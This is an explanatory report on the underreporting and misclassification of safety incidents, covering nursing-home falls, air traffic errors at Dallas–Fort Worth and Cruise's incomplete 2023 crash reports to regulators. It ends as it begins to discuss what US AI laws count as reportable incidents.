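Residents of the homes that reported least went to hospital after a fall almost as often as residents of the homes that reported most, but the homes that reported least had a published rate 29% lower. Of the other two groups, homes in the middle group had more falls than those in the top group but published a lower rate.

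The same thing can happen to a family choosing between two homes. In this invented example, each home has 200 long-stay residents, and nobody has more than one serious fall:

| | Elm House | Oak House |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residents with a major-injury fall | 12 | 8 |
| Falls the home reports | 4 | 8 |
| True rate | 6% | 4% |
| Published rate | 2% | 4% |

Elm House looks twice as safe as Oak House, although its residents are 50% more likely to have a serious fall. It also appears better than the national average of 3.4%, while Oak House appears worse. The published rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of falls reported:

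published rate = true rate × share reported

Oak House reports three times as large a share of its falls as Elm House, so Elm House could have almost three times as many falls and still rank first. If a new manager at Elm House started reporting every fall, its published rate would triple with no additional injuries.

Homes' true reporting rates probably differ less than the 33% and 94% figures suggest. Homes in the lowest group had an average of only 6.5 of these falls over the seven years, so a home could end up there by chance. If every home had the same 60% chance of reporting each fall, a home with six falls would end up in the lowest group 18% of the time and in the highest group 23% of the time. Chance can't explain the differences between large states, though. Homes in California failed to report 61% of falls.

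Homes with more falls still tend to publish higher rates, but the published rates understate the differences between homes. Sanghavi and colleagues ranked homes by the falls recorded in 2014 hospital bills and divided them into fifths. The fifth with the most falls had 6.0 per 100 residents and the fifth with the fewest had 1.1, a more than fivefold difference. Their average published rates were 4.14% and 2.65%, a difference of only about 56%. For individual homes, the correlation between the two rates was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation is weak partly because of chance, since most homes have only a few serious falls a year.

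Overall star ratings depend on much more than falls. According to a law firm's summary, AGG's *OIG Reports Examine Trends in Nursing Home Fall Incidents and Underreporting*, HHS OIG found higher rates of serious falls, measured from hospital bills, at homes with fewer stars. But five-star homes failed to report 45% of their falls, about the same as the 43% at one-star homes, so a high rating does not indicate honest or careful reporting.

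### Gaming or poor record-keeping

HHS OIG did not determine why homes left falls out. A panel convened for CMS considered three possible causes, described in RTI International's *Standing Technical Expert Panel (TEP) for the Falls with Major Injury* (2025). Staff may think that only the injuries listed on the form count as major, they may never learn what the hospital diagnosed, or they may want to avoid a poor score.

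Confusion about the form's list of injuries can't explain much of the gap in the two national studies, because both counted only the kinds of injury listed. It is also unlikely that staff simply didn't know the diagnosis for the falls in the 2020 study, since all of those residents came back to the same home. Staff could have read the hospital's records and corrected the form, although a busy home may not do this reliably.

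The study's breakdown by type of resident implies that homes recorded some kind of fall for about 77% of the cases, but a major injury for only 57.5%. Nearly half of the missing reports may therefore be falls that staff noticed but recorded as less serious. Homes could be downgrading injuries to protect their ratings, or staff could be filling in the form before they hear from the hospital and never updating it. The recorded fall might also be a different, milder one.

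Falls from before a resident moved in give mixed evidence of gaming. The form asks about these falls separately, and homes, which have no reason to hide them, recorded 94.3% of the serious ones from the month before admission. This makes gaming look more likely, because homes ought to know even more about falls in their own building. But the high rate may also reflect that staff take a history when someone arrives, and a recent broken hip is hard to miss. Homes recorded only about 41% of serious falls from two to six months before admission, which didn't count against them either, so they evidently miss many falls even when they have no motive to hide them.

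Several other patterns also point to poor records:

- Homes left out short-stay residents' falls twice as often as long-stay residents' falls, although only the long-stay rate affects the stars.
- States where homes reported more of their falls tended to report fewer of their severe pressure ulcers, which are wounds from lying or sitting too long. Both count towards the stars, so a home gaming its rating would have reason to leave out both.
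- Homes with the most falls had the most to hide, but they reported a slightly larger share than homes with the fewest (67.9% against 62.2%).
- Homes that reported most of their falls had more hours of nursing by registered nurses, so staff may have had more time for paperwork.

Nursing homes also gained little from hiding falls. In Sanghavi and Chen's data, homes that reported the smallest share of falls averaged 3.69 stars for quality, compared with 3.52 for those that reported the largest share, but had a slightly lower overall rating.

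Some homes game their ratings. In March 2026, HHS OIG reported that homes had falsely diagnosed residents with schizophrenia, which kept the homes' use of antipsychotic drugs from counting against them, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Nursing homes falsely label patients schizophrenic to sedate them, OIG says*. The industry's lobbying group replied that the 40 inspection reports behind the finding came from a small, selected group of homes. In its response to the 2025 report on falls, CMS acknowledged that homes may record residents' conditions inaccurately to avoid poor scores.

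The evidence suggests that poor record-keeping accounts for most of the missing falls, and that gaming accounts for a smaller share, which nobody has measured. Nursing homes, like hospitals coding infections, gain little from keeping better records, because a home that records its missing falls will publish a higher rate.

### Medicare adds hospital bills to the fall rate

HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* recommended that CMS make the homes' fall data more complete and consider similar improvements to other measures. CMS agreed with both recommendations, but the report's web page still lists them as unimplemented, with an update expected in January 2027. CMS has also set up a program to check selected homes' assessments against their medical records. Inspectors who find three or more inaccurate assessments, and signs that staff knew they were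 wrong, should refer the case to HHS OIG.

The larger change is to the fall rate itself. Under the method set out in RTI International's *Long-Stay Nursing Home* (2025), a resident counts if any one of these is true:

1. The home's assessment shows a fall with a major injury.
2. The assessment shows a fall, and a hospital bill shows a major injury.
3. A hospital bill shows both the fall and the major injury.

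The first is the old measure. The second would catch injuries that homes had downgraded, but only the third can catch falls that a home left out entirely. The 12 members of the expert panel split evenly over whether to include the third. One objection was that hospitals don't have to enter the code for a fall and aren't paid to. A home near a hospital that rarely uses the code would look safer than one near a hospital that always does.

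CMS included all three in the new measure, which covers emergency visits and observation stays as well as admissions, and draws on Medicaid as well as Medicare records. The measure takes effect on January 1, 2027, and CMS is expected to publish the first rates that October, according to Skilled Nursing News' *‘Little Opportunity to Prepare’* (2026). If hospitals had treated and correctly coded all 12 of Elm House's falls, its published rate would rise from 2% to 6%, and it would rank below Oak House.

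Jessie McGill, of an association for nurses in post-acute care, warned that homes' rates could worsen without any increase in falls. Rates should worsen if homes have been leaving falls out, but hospitals' coding mistakes could have the same effect. The new measure also counts more kinds of injury, such as damage to internal organs, so a jump in 2027 won't be a reliable estimate of how many falls homes had failed to report.

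Medicare payments from 2027 will depend partly on homes' long-stay fall rates, measured since 2025, so reputation will no longer be the only direct incentive. Researchers could use this change to look for gaming by checking whether homes began to omit more long-stay falls from their own assessments while their reporting of short-stay falls stayed the same.

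## Air traffic errors at Dallas–Fort Worth and the move to no-blame reporting

Air traffic control facilities keep better records of their mistakes than nursing homes keep of falls, because their computers store aircraft positions and the conversations between controllers and pilots. Managers at the radar facility for Dallas/Fort Worth International Airport (DFW) still undercounted controllers' errors for most of the years between 1997 and 2007. At first they rarely replayed the recordings, and later they misclassified what the recordings showed.

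The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation safety and also employs the controllers, so FAA managers were judging FAA staff. Controllers at this facility guide aircraft approaching or leaving the area's airports, and normally have to keep them at least 3 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. When someone suspected that two aircraft had come too close, the managers investigated and classified the event:

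| Classification | What happened | Counts as a controller's error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operational error | The controller let aircraft get closer than 90% of the minimum distance | Yes |
| Operational deviation | An aircraft entered another controller's airspace without proper coordination | Yes |
| Pilot deviation | The pilot broke a federal aviation rule | No |
| Non-event | The aircraft stayed far enough apart | No |

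Suppose a controller lets two aircraft at the same altitude pass 2.5 miles apart. This is an operational error because the distance is less than 2.7 miles, which is 90% of the required 3 miles. If the pilot also made a mistake, managers should record both errors. If they blame only the pilot, the event drops out of the facility's error count.

### Seven years of taking controllers' word

Anne Whiteman, a controller at the facility, reported three incidents to government hotlines in 2002. FAA headquarters confirmed that two of them were unreported errors but treated them as isolated cases. In March 2004 she went to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency that handles whistleblowers' disclosures, and it referred her allegations to the Transportation Department. She also said that she had faced retaliation from her superiors and harassment from coworkers.

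The department's inspector general found that a former facility manager had introduced an honor system (Mead 2005, *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON*). When someone suspected an error, a supervisor asked the controllers whether they had kept the aircraft far enough apart. If they said yes, the supervisor closed the case. Controllers had good reason to say yes, because FAA policy was to take those who made errors off radar duty and retrain them. A written order from 2000 banned staff from using the recordings "until an error is declared".

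Investigators replayed recordings of 15 suspected errors from May and June 2004 that supervisors had dismissed, and found that five were real. A new manager then ordered supervisors to check the recordings for every suspected error. The facility had declared 2 errors between January 1 and June 24, and it declared 36 in the rest of the year. Most of the increase probably came from the new checks rather than from controllers making more errors.

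Whiteman largely blamed a prize scheme that gave every controller four hours off if the facility went 90 days without an error. Mead disagreed. The honor system was several years older than the scheme, which awarded the time off only once before the FAA dropped it. One supervisor offered another motive, saying the former manager had told him that his performance ratings depended on the number of errors.

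Mead also had evidence that other facilities were missing errors. Only 20 of the FAA's 524 facilities, the *en route centers* that control aircraft at high altitude, could detect errors automatically. They handled about a quarter of air traffic operations but reported 684 errors in fiscal year 2003, compared with 501 at all the other facilities. That is about four times as many errors per operation. The comparison is rough, because en route centers have to keep aircraft farther apart.

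### From controller's error to pilot's error

After the first inquiry, DFW's managers started investigating suspected errors. But Whiteman and two other whistleblowers said the cover-up had continued, and in July 2007 the U.S. Office of Special Counsel ordered another inquiry. *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (Scovel, 2008) found that managers had misclassified 62 events between November 2005 and July 2007, labeling 39 as pilot deviations and 23 as non-events. Fifty-two of the 62 were operational errors, including 15 in the two most serious categories.

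The facility had three radar sensors, which could give slightly different distances for the same event. Managers often used a sensor that showed enough separation instead of the one that fed the controller's screen. They closed other cases by saying that controllers and pilots had coordinated in advance, although recordings showed the coordination came too late. In one case a manager blamed a pilot for turning too slowly, but the controller had given the instruction too late for the pilot to keep the required distance.

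On May 17, 2007, a controller forgot to tell an arriving American Eagle pilot to contact the tower. The tower controller didn't see the plane and, when it was about 2 miles from landing, cleared a Boeing 757 to take off from a nearby runway. Without permission to land, the American Eagle pilot had to abandon the approach. Managers closed the case as a non-event, but Scovel's investigators put it in the most serious category of error.

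Scovel concluded that the misclassification was intentional. Two managers said they saw it as their job to find a way, within the rules, to avoid blaming controllers. Regional safety staff had warned the facility that some of its pilot deviations were obviously controllers' errors, but its managers ignored the warnings. Investigators found that 8 of the facility's 32 pilot deviations from March to July 2007 (25%) should have been classified as controllers' errors, compared with 14 of 533 (about 3%) at other similar facilities.

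The motive is less clear. AINonline's *Washington Report* (2008) noted that managers received bonuses for low error counts, but Scovel found no evidence that pay had contributed. Raises depended on the whole FAA meeting at least 27 of 30 targets. Reducing errors was only one target, and DFW was one of more than 125 facilities like it. Reputation may have mattered more. In August 2007 the FAA named DFW its region's large radar facility of the year, partly for its error count, even though the official who presented the award knew about the investigation. The FAA later rescinded it, according to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Special Counsel's Report Substantiates Cover-up of Operational Errors* (2008).

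The problem seems to have been local to Dallas–Fort Worth. Dobbs (2009), in *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors*, sampled 372 pilot deviations and other events at 13 other facilities and found only three that staff had misclassified. But at facilities without automatic detection, the auditors could check only events that staff had already logged, so a facility that relied on controllers to report errors could have passed even if some went unreported.

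### Why the first inquiry had not cured it

In 2005 the FAA promised two years of unannounced inspections at DFW, but the last one took place that June, four months after Mead's report. After that, FAA safety officials worked from their offices, reviewing some radar data and having the facility fill in a self-assessment. Its managers reported "100% compliance", and nobody checked. The FAA later told FlightGlobal, "Our commitment was not executed upon appropriately."

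In March 2007, FAA auditors called the facility's review process "commendable", although managers had used it to record 23 controller errors as non-events.

FAA flight inspectors should have caught the false pilot deviations. But many airlines took part in a voluntary program that protected pilots who reported safety problems, and inspectors passed those airlines' cases to the program without checking who was at fault. If the program decided the pilot had done nothing wrong, it dropped the case without telling DFW to look again at the controller. Two aircraft could therefore come too close without the mistake counting against anyone.

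Missing recordings made checking harder. Inspectors had 90 days to complete an investigation, but facilities like DFW had to keep radar data for only 45 days. The facility's quality assurance manager also had a conflict of interest, because the managers who stood to gain from a low error count wrote his performance reviews. After the first inquiry, managers had to investigate suspected errors, but they still classified the results.

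### Automatic detection of errors

In 2008 the FAA removed DFW's manager and assistant manager. It also decided that facility managers would no longer classify events, and in January 2012 it moved investigations to three regional offices.

The FAA also stopped warning facilities when headquarters would check their monthly radar audits. In the six months before the change, facilities reported no errors from these audits. In the three months after it, they reported 10 errors and three minor losses of separation.

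The FAA introduced the Traffic Analysis and Review Program (TARP) at airport radar facilities so that it wouldn't have to rely on controllers to report themselves. The software sends an alert whenever two aircraft seem to have come too close, and staff then check whether they did. But as of 2013, staff investigated only alerts in which aircraft had kept less than 70% of the required distance, according to Guzzetti (2013), in *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation*. If the minimum was 3 miles and a controller let two aircraft get 2.4 miles apart, TARP would detect the error, but staff wouldn't investigate because the cutoff was 2.1 miles.

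The FAA set this limit because its regional offices had 16 investigators to do work that had previously occupied at least 300 people, many of them part-time. It expected a full review of TARP data to add 600 to 900 reports a day, or roughly 40 to 55 for each investigator. It planned to hire more investigators.

### What controllers and pilots are promised

In July 2008 the FAA started the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), which lets controllers report their own mistakes without punishment. Hank Krakowski, who ran the FAA's air traffic operations, told The Washington Times (2008) that such reporting would "help to remove a punitive safety culture".

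Controllers could already use the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the FAA and which also accepts reports from pilots. The table compares ASRS with ATSAP as it stood in 2012. The ATSAP information comes from Guzzetti (2012), *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight*, and the ASRS information comes from the FAA's *AC 00-46F* (2021) and CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*.

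| | ATSAP | ASRS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who handles reports | A committee from FAA management, the controllers' union and the FAA's safety oversight office | NASA |
| Deadline | 24 hours after learning of the event, with broad exceptions | 10 days after the violation, or after the person became aware of it |
| Protection | No discipline once the committee accepts the report | No fine or license suspension, and the FAA can't use the report as evidence |
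| Excluded | Gross negligence, crimes, substance abuse and deliberate falsification | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents and lack of competence |
| What can still happen | Coaching by a manager, or training if the committee agrees | The FAA can find a violation using other evidence |

Suppose a pilot accidentally climbs above her assigned altitude and reports it to NASA the next day. NASA normally removes her name within 72 hours, according to the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*. The FAA can't use her report against her, but it can still prove the violation from radar data. If it does, it may record the violation but can't fine her or suspend her license. She can keep filing reports, but if the FAA finds another violation within five years, it can punish her for that one.

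ATSAP gives controllers stronger protection, because the FAA can't discipline a controller whose report is accepted, even if radar clearly shows the mistake. The committee must resolve each case unanimously, so the union can block a result it considers unfair.

### Was the rise in errors good news?

Recorded errors had been fairly stable across the country, but they rose by 53% in fiscal year 2010:

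| Fiscal year | Operational errors |
| --- | --- |
| 2006 | 1,338 |
| 2007 | 1,391 |
| 2008 | 1,349 |
| 2009 | 1,234 |
| 2010 | 1,887 |
| 2011 | 1,895 |

Recorded air traffic errors at DFW rose from 84 in 2009 to 143 in 2010. Errors also rose nationally, which the FAA attributed mostly to better reporting through programs such as ATSAP and TARP. If so, the increase was good news, because the FAA was learning about mistakes it had previously missed. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Incident Reporting Systems* describes how the FAA's improved data collection at first alarmed outsiders. Congressional committees asked the inspector general's office to find out why the count had risen.

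Guzzetti found that better reporting was only part of the explanation. En route centers had detected errors automatically for years, but their count also rose, by 39%. He also found that 147 of the additional errors were landings in Southern California. A waiver had allowed aircraft to land closer together there until FAA safety officials revoked it and reclassified the landings as errors. Subtracting these two groups from his totals leaves all the other errors:

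| | 2009 | 2010 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| En route centers | 353 | 489 | 136 |
| Reclassified California landings | 0 | 147 | 147 |
| All other errors | 881 | 1,251 | 370 |
| Total | 1,234 | 1,887 | 653 |

If the increase at en route centers was real, better reporting can explain at most the 370 errors in the third row, or 57% of the total increase. It would explain all 370 only if controllers elsewhere made no more mistakes than before. If their mistakes also rose by 39%, that rise would account for about 340 of the 370, leaving about 30 for better reporting to explain.

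The increase at en route centers may not have been entirely real either, because staff there still decided whether each alert was a controller's error. The FAA had also become stricter about controllers who failed to correct pilots who repeated instructions wrongly, and better replay tools had made errors easier to confirm.

Serious errors are probably harder to overlook, and errors in the two most serious categories rose 36%, from 2.44 to 3.32 per million operations. This suggests that much of the increase was real, although some of the California landings may have fallen into these categories. Errors in the most serious category alone rose from 37 to 43, which could easily be chance.

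The totals also depended on what counted as a single error. In August 2011, controllers at Charlotte, North Carolina, cleared 157 takeoffs and landings while part of a disabled plane was too close to the runway. The FAA first counted each one as a runway incursion but later reclassified them all as non-events. If it had kept them as errors, the 2011 count would have risen by 9% instead of staying almost level. In California, a single decision about a waiver had added 147 errors.

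The FAA could also have checked ATSAP's reports. About half of ATSAP's event reports concerned events missing from the FAA's official database, and there were 5,279 of these reports in fiscal year 2011. Many probably did not describe operational errors, and several controllers could report the same event, but the number is large compared with the official count of 1,895. Guzzetti recommended adding the missing losses of separation to the count. The FAA objected that this would raise legal and technical problems and said that TARP already caught the vast majority, but Guzzetti knew of no attempt to compare the two sources.

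In 2011 the FAA also set a target of no more than 20 high-risk events per 1,000 losses of separation, which can reward fuller reporting. A region that records 25 high-risk events among 1,000 losses misses the target. If it records another 250 minor losses, its rate falls to 20 per 1,000 and it meets the target. Managers therefore have a reason to record minor losses, but they can also meet the target by recording trivial ones, without making flights any safer.

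### Does protection shield poor controllers?

Guzzetti warned that staff might come to see ATSAP as an "amnesty program". Its committees had accepted a report about a controller who was watching a video player on duty, which Guzzetti considered misconduct for managers to handle. The committees also rarely ordered training, doing so for 108 of about 8,500 event reports (1.3%) in fiscal year 2011.

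In one case, a trainee controller let a small plane and a Boeing 737 come dangerously close. The facility's managers asked for more training, but the committee refused because the trainee had no history of poor performance. The trainee had been certified to work that position for only eight days, which left little time for such a history to develop.

The argument for protection is that without it the FAA might never hear about many of these mistakes. Committee members said they did not follow up on events that managers didn't know about because doing so would expose controllers and discourage reports. DFW's honor system shows how little controllers may admit when admitting a mistake can take them off radar duty. Reports to ATSAP also led to fixes. For example, after controllers in Chicago reported problems with telling pilots that construction had shortened a runway, the FAA issued an order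 that corrected the problem nationwide.

This is a good argument against punishing controllers who report honest mistakes, but a weaker one against training them. When managers already know about an error, training the controller doesn't reveal a confidential report. The low training figure doesn't show how many controllers needed training, since many reports may have described minor mistakes or faulty equipment. Some managers also wrongly believed they couldn't discuss an event with a controller who had reported it, although the rules allowed coaching. Better instructions to managers would fix that without weakening controllers' protection.

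## Cruise's 2023 crash report and the counting of self-driving failures

Managers at Dallas–Fort Worth kept errors out of the count by blaming pilots. Cruise, a self-driving car company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), reported its worst crash on time, and the crash was correctly counted as one crash. But its written report did not say that the car had dragged a woman along the street.

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a Nissan hit a pedestrian in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked, hit the woman and stopped. Cruise later explained that its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over with her trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet before stopping again.

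Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what employees had known and what they had told regulators. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but none of the regulators. Cruise made the review public in January 2024 by filing it with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024).

### What Cruise knew and what it said

A contractor who reached the scene that night saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car stopped. His photographs were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m., though the database doesn't show who looked at them. At 3:45 a.m. Cruise's director of systems integrity, working from the car's data, wrote in a chat channel with 77 employees that the car might have moved one or two car lengths with the woman underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6:00 a.m. crisis meeting that discussed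 this. At 6:28 a.m. someone posted a link to a 45-second video from nine of the car's cameras, showing the car dragging her.

Most of Cruise's conversations with outsiders came after that. They included calls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, and with two state agencies that had issued Cruise permits, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

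| Time on October 3 | Audience | What Cruise disclosed about the dragging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12:53 a.m. | Public | Nothing (the authors of the statement didn't know yet) |
| 8:28 a.m. | DMV director, by email | Nothing |
| 9:05 a.m. | Mayor's office | Played the full video over a poor connection, without mentioning it |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Nothing (the video cut out first) |
| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and highway patrol | Disputed video, no spoken mention |
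| About 12:30 p.m. | CPUC, by phone | Nothing |
| 1:40 p.m. | NHTSA | Sent the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | NHTSA | Filed a written report that didn't mention it |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transit, police and fire officials | Played the full video and confirmed it when asked |

Cruise's staff planned to play the video for NHTSA and answer questions, reasoning that "the video speaks for itself". Notes from the meeting to prepare for the call record a company lawyer's view that the car's second movement was the "biggest issue candidly". But when the video failed, nobody described what the regulators had missed. Someone on the call said that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. Participants disagree about whether a Cruise employee or a regulator said this first, but nobody from Cruise told the regulators that the car had done this.

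The 3:30 p.m. meeting was the only one that day where the full video played without trouble. An official noticed the car's second movement and asked to see it again, and Cruise's staff played the video up to half a dozen times. This supports the staff's claim that they expected the video to start a discussion, but it also makes it hard to see how DMV officials could have watched the whole video that morning without asking about the dragging. The DMV says the footage it saw ended at the car's first stop. A forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Cruise's review concluded that staff had probably played the full video but that connection problems may well have hidden the dragging.

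After midnight, Cruise's communications staff drafted a line for the press saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They didn't yet know this was wrong. At 6:45 a.m. senior leaders discussed the fact that the car had dragged her and decided not to correct the company's public statement. Staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line into the afternoon, along with a video that ended before the dragging, and several outlets published the claim. Two days later a *Forbes* reporter asked Cruise directly whether its car had dragged the woman, and Cruise chose not to answer.

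Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with early news reports that left out the Nissan and wrongly blamed their car for the whole crash. They corrected that error but not another one that helped the company.

### A filed report with a missing sentence

NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles within a day of learning about them, and to update each report after ten days. The order covers crashes in which the self-driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't avoid reporting a crash by switching the system off at the last moment. On the form, NHTSA also asks for a narrative of "the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

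Cruise filed its one-day report on time. If NHTSA had only counted reports, or checked Cruise's crashes against police records, it would have found nothing wrong. The report's narrative said that the Nissan and then the Cruise car hit the woman, but it left out what the Cruise car did next. An analyst reading it would have learned only that the car couldn't avoid someone thrown in front of it. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to fix the failure that happened in the part the report omitted.

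Cruise had assigned the report to a paralegal, who told investigators that he didn't know about the dragging. He sent his draft for approval to colleagues including the lawyer who had raised the "biggest issue" that morning. Another recipient had written after the NHTSA call that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and that he expected questions about it. Among other edits, the recipients changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian". According to the review, nobody discussed adding the dragging.

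The ten-day report repeated the omission because of a misunderstanding. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates on the incident, particularly on the pedestrian's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no news of her condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and reported that there were no updates. Cruise required a supervisor's approval only for changes to the narrative, so nobody checked the paralegal's decision to leave it unchanged.

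| Document | Date in 2023 | What it said about the dragging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-day report to NHTSA | October 3 | Nothing |
| Ten-day report to NHTSA | October 10 or 11 (sources differ) | Nothing |
| Written reply to the CPUC | October 19 | The car tried to pull over, with no mention of the woman underneath |
| Public blog post | October 24 | The car pulled her forward about 20 feet |
| Updated report to NHTSA | November 3 | The car pulled her forward |

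Even in November, a Cruise lawyer argued that the updated report didn't need to mention the dragging because a separate recall notice would. At GM's urging, Cruise's chief legal officer had it included anyway.

Some employees thought the order only required them to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred and describe the collision itself. The words "post-crash details" make that reading hard to defend, but Cruise staff may have been following it before this crash. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024), a settlement with the company, records that Cruise reviewed its past reports and added necessary details to four others, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. If staff routinely wrote narrow descriptions, the October omission could have happened without a special plan to hide anything. That routine would still have favored Cruise, because the missing details concerned what its self-driving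 system had done.

### Two accounts of intent

Cruise's review blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It found that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. The best evidence against such intent is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video about an hour before it filed the incomplete report, which someone determined to hide the dragging from NHTSA would have been unlikely to do. Before the NHTSA call, employees had also chosen the full video over a shorter one because they didn't want to "be accused of hiding the ball".

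Other evidence is less favorable to Cruise. Two people told Quinn Emanuel that a colleague was relieved after the DMV meeting, and one recalled the colleague saying something like "we dodged a bullet". When the DMV asked for footage from all nine cameras, Cruise prepared a longer video from six, without the lower front views that showed the movement most clearly. DMV officials objected at once, and Cruise uploaded the full video that day. Staff said they had been trying to meet a request for several minutes of footage, and the nine-camera video was too short.

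Ten months after the review, Cruise accepted a harsher account of its conduct. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report* (2024), a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, announced a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. Cruise admitted the charge in a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets it avoid trial if it meets certain conditions for three years.

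Neither the review nor the admission is neutral. The companies under scrutiny paid for the review, and it didn't include the regulators' side. The admission was part of a bargain, and a company might accept a $500,000 fine to avoid a trial even if it disagreed with parts of the charge. An admission against the company's own interest still deserves considerable weight, as does the fact that people who knew about the dragging received the draft report and left it out. The decision to keep the dragging from the press was the most clearly deliberate. The omission from the NHTSA reports seems to have come partly from the same wish to keep attention on the Nissan, and partly because the person writing the report knew less than the people checking it.

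Luu, an engineer who published a condensed version of the review, argues that the conduct it condemns is normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies are. If so, AI developers, many of which come from the same culture, may also give incomplete accounts like Cruise's.

### What the omission cost

Three authorities fined Cruise over what it had disclosed:

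| Authority | Payment | Other terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NHTSA | $1,500,000 | At least two years of extra reports and meetings |
| Justice Department | $500,000 | Three years of cooperation and a safety compliance program |
| CPUC | $112,500 | – |

Cruise first offered the CPUC $75,000, although the cover-up allegations could have led to a $1.5 million fine, according to Fortune (2024). Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* gives the final figure.

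The three payments totaled about $2.1 million, a small amount compared with Cruise's other losses. On October 24 the DMV suspended the company's permits to run cars without drivers in California, effective immediately. Within days Cruise stopped driverless operations across the United States. GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off nearly a quarter of Cruise's almost 4,000 employees, according to a later Fortune article (2024). The chief executive resigned, and Cruise fired nine executives, according to Claims Journal (2024).

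The omission did not cause all of these losses. The DMV said it suspended the permits because Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging and because its cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved in a crash. Even if Cruise had described everything on the first morning, it might have lost its permits for a while and would probably have had to fix its software. The DMV also complained that it had learned about the dragging from another agency, and highway patrol officials told Cruise they felt "punked". That anger probably sped up the suspension, and it gave Cruise less chance to negotiate. A last-minute call from Cruise's chief executive to the DMV's director did not help.

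The fines would have been a weak deterrent for anyone at Cruise weighing up the one-day report, since a robotaxi business can absorb $2 million. The risk of losing the permits was a much stronger deterrent, but only if staff expected the DMV to find out and to care. They had little reason to think the dragging would stay secret, because NHTSA had the video by then. One Cruise engineer wrote afterwards that it had been "predictable" that the DMV would come to understand everything.

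### What counts as a disengagement

Cruise's crash reports gave the correct count but an incomplete description. California also collected a count that many people used to rank self-driving companies, but the companies disagreed about what to include in it.

A *disengagement* occurs when a car's self-driving mode shuts off because the technology has failed or a human test driver has to take over for safety. Companies with a DMV testing permit had to report their disengagements and the miles they had driven each year. The DMV published the reports, and journalists used them to rank the companies by miles per disengagement.

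The rule covered only takeovers needed for safety, so a company had to judge what its car would have done without the takeover. Suppose a test driver takes over because the car seems slow to brake for a cyclist. One company counts this, while another replays the scene in a simulator, finds that the car would have stopped in time, and leaves it out. If each company has 400 takeovers in 100,000 miles and the first counts them all, it reports one disengagement every 250 miles. If the second excludes 380 of its takeovers after simulating them, it reports one every 5,000 miles and looks 20 times better.

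Self-driving companies have used different methods to decide which takeovers to report. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, used simulations to help decide which ones to include in its first report. Apple changed its method partway through its report for 2018. Through June it counted every takeover and shutdown, about 76,500 in roughly 24,600 miles, or three per mile. From July it counted only those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation, and it reported 28 in about 56,000 miles, or one every 2,000 miles. Apple's software may have improved that summer, but the change in method must explain most of this roughly 6,000-fold drop in the rate.

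Apple disclosed the change, so this wasn't concealment, and a count of every takeover does include many that don't matter. But the difference between Apple's earlier figure and another company's filtered one would have reflected their definitions more than their cars' performance.

Even with one definition, the rates would have been hard to compare. Downtown San Francisco is much harder to drive in than a quiet suburb or a freeway, and a company could lower its rate by testing on easy roads or by doing its hardest tests in another state. A public ranking also gave companies a reason to tell test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would lower the rate but make the tests more dangerous.

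The reports also stopped being useful when companies began carrying paying passengers without a driver. They covered only cars operating under a testing permit, and a commercial service needed a deployment permit. Cruise's car was operating under a deployment permit on October 2, when it was involved in the most serious crash in the company's history. The same distinction applied to the DMV's collision form for self-driving cars, which asks for a narrative. Cruise concluded that only cars on a testing permit needed that form, so it filed a different DMV form, which covered insurance information and had no space to describe the crash.

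In April 2025 the DMV proposed replacing the disengagement report with reports on more specific events, including system failures that affect driving and cars that get stuck on the road. Companies would still have to decide which failures affect driving. A stuck car leaves less room for interpretation. Other drivers, police and firefighters can also see it, so the DMV could check a company's reports against theirs.

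## What American and European AI laws count as a reportable incident

California's AI law covers only four kinds of event, and three of them require actual harm, so a company that builds the most advanced AI models may go years without an event to report. By comparison, Apple counted about 76,500 disengagements in half a year of testing self-driving cars.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained or begun training a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) states that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a *critical safety incident* in identical terms. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes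 RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

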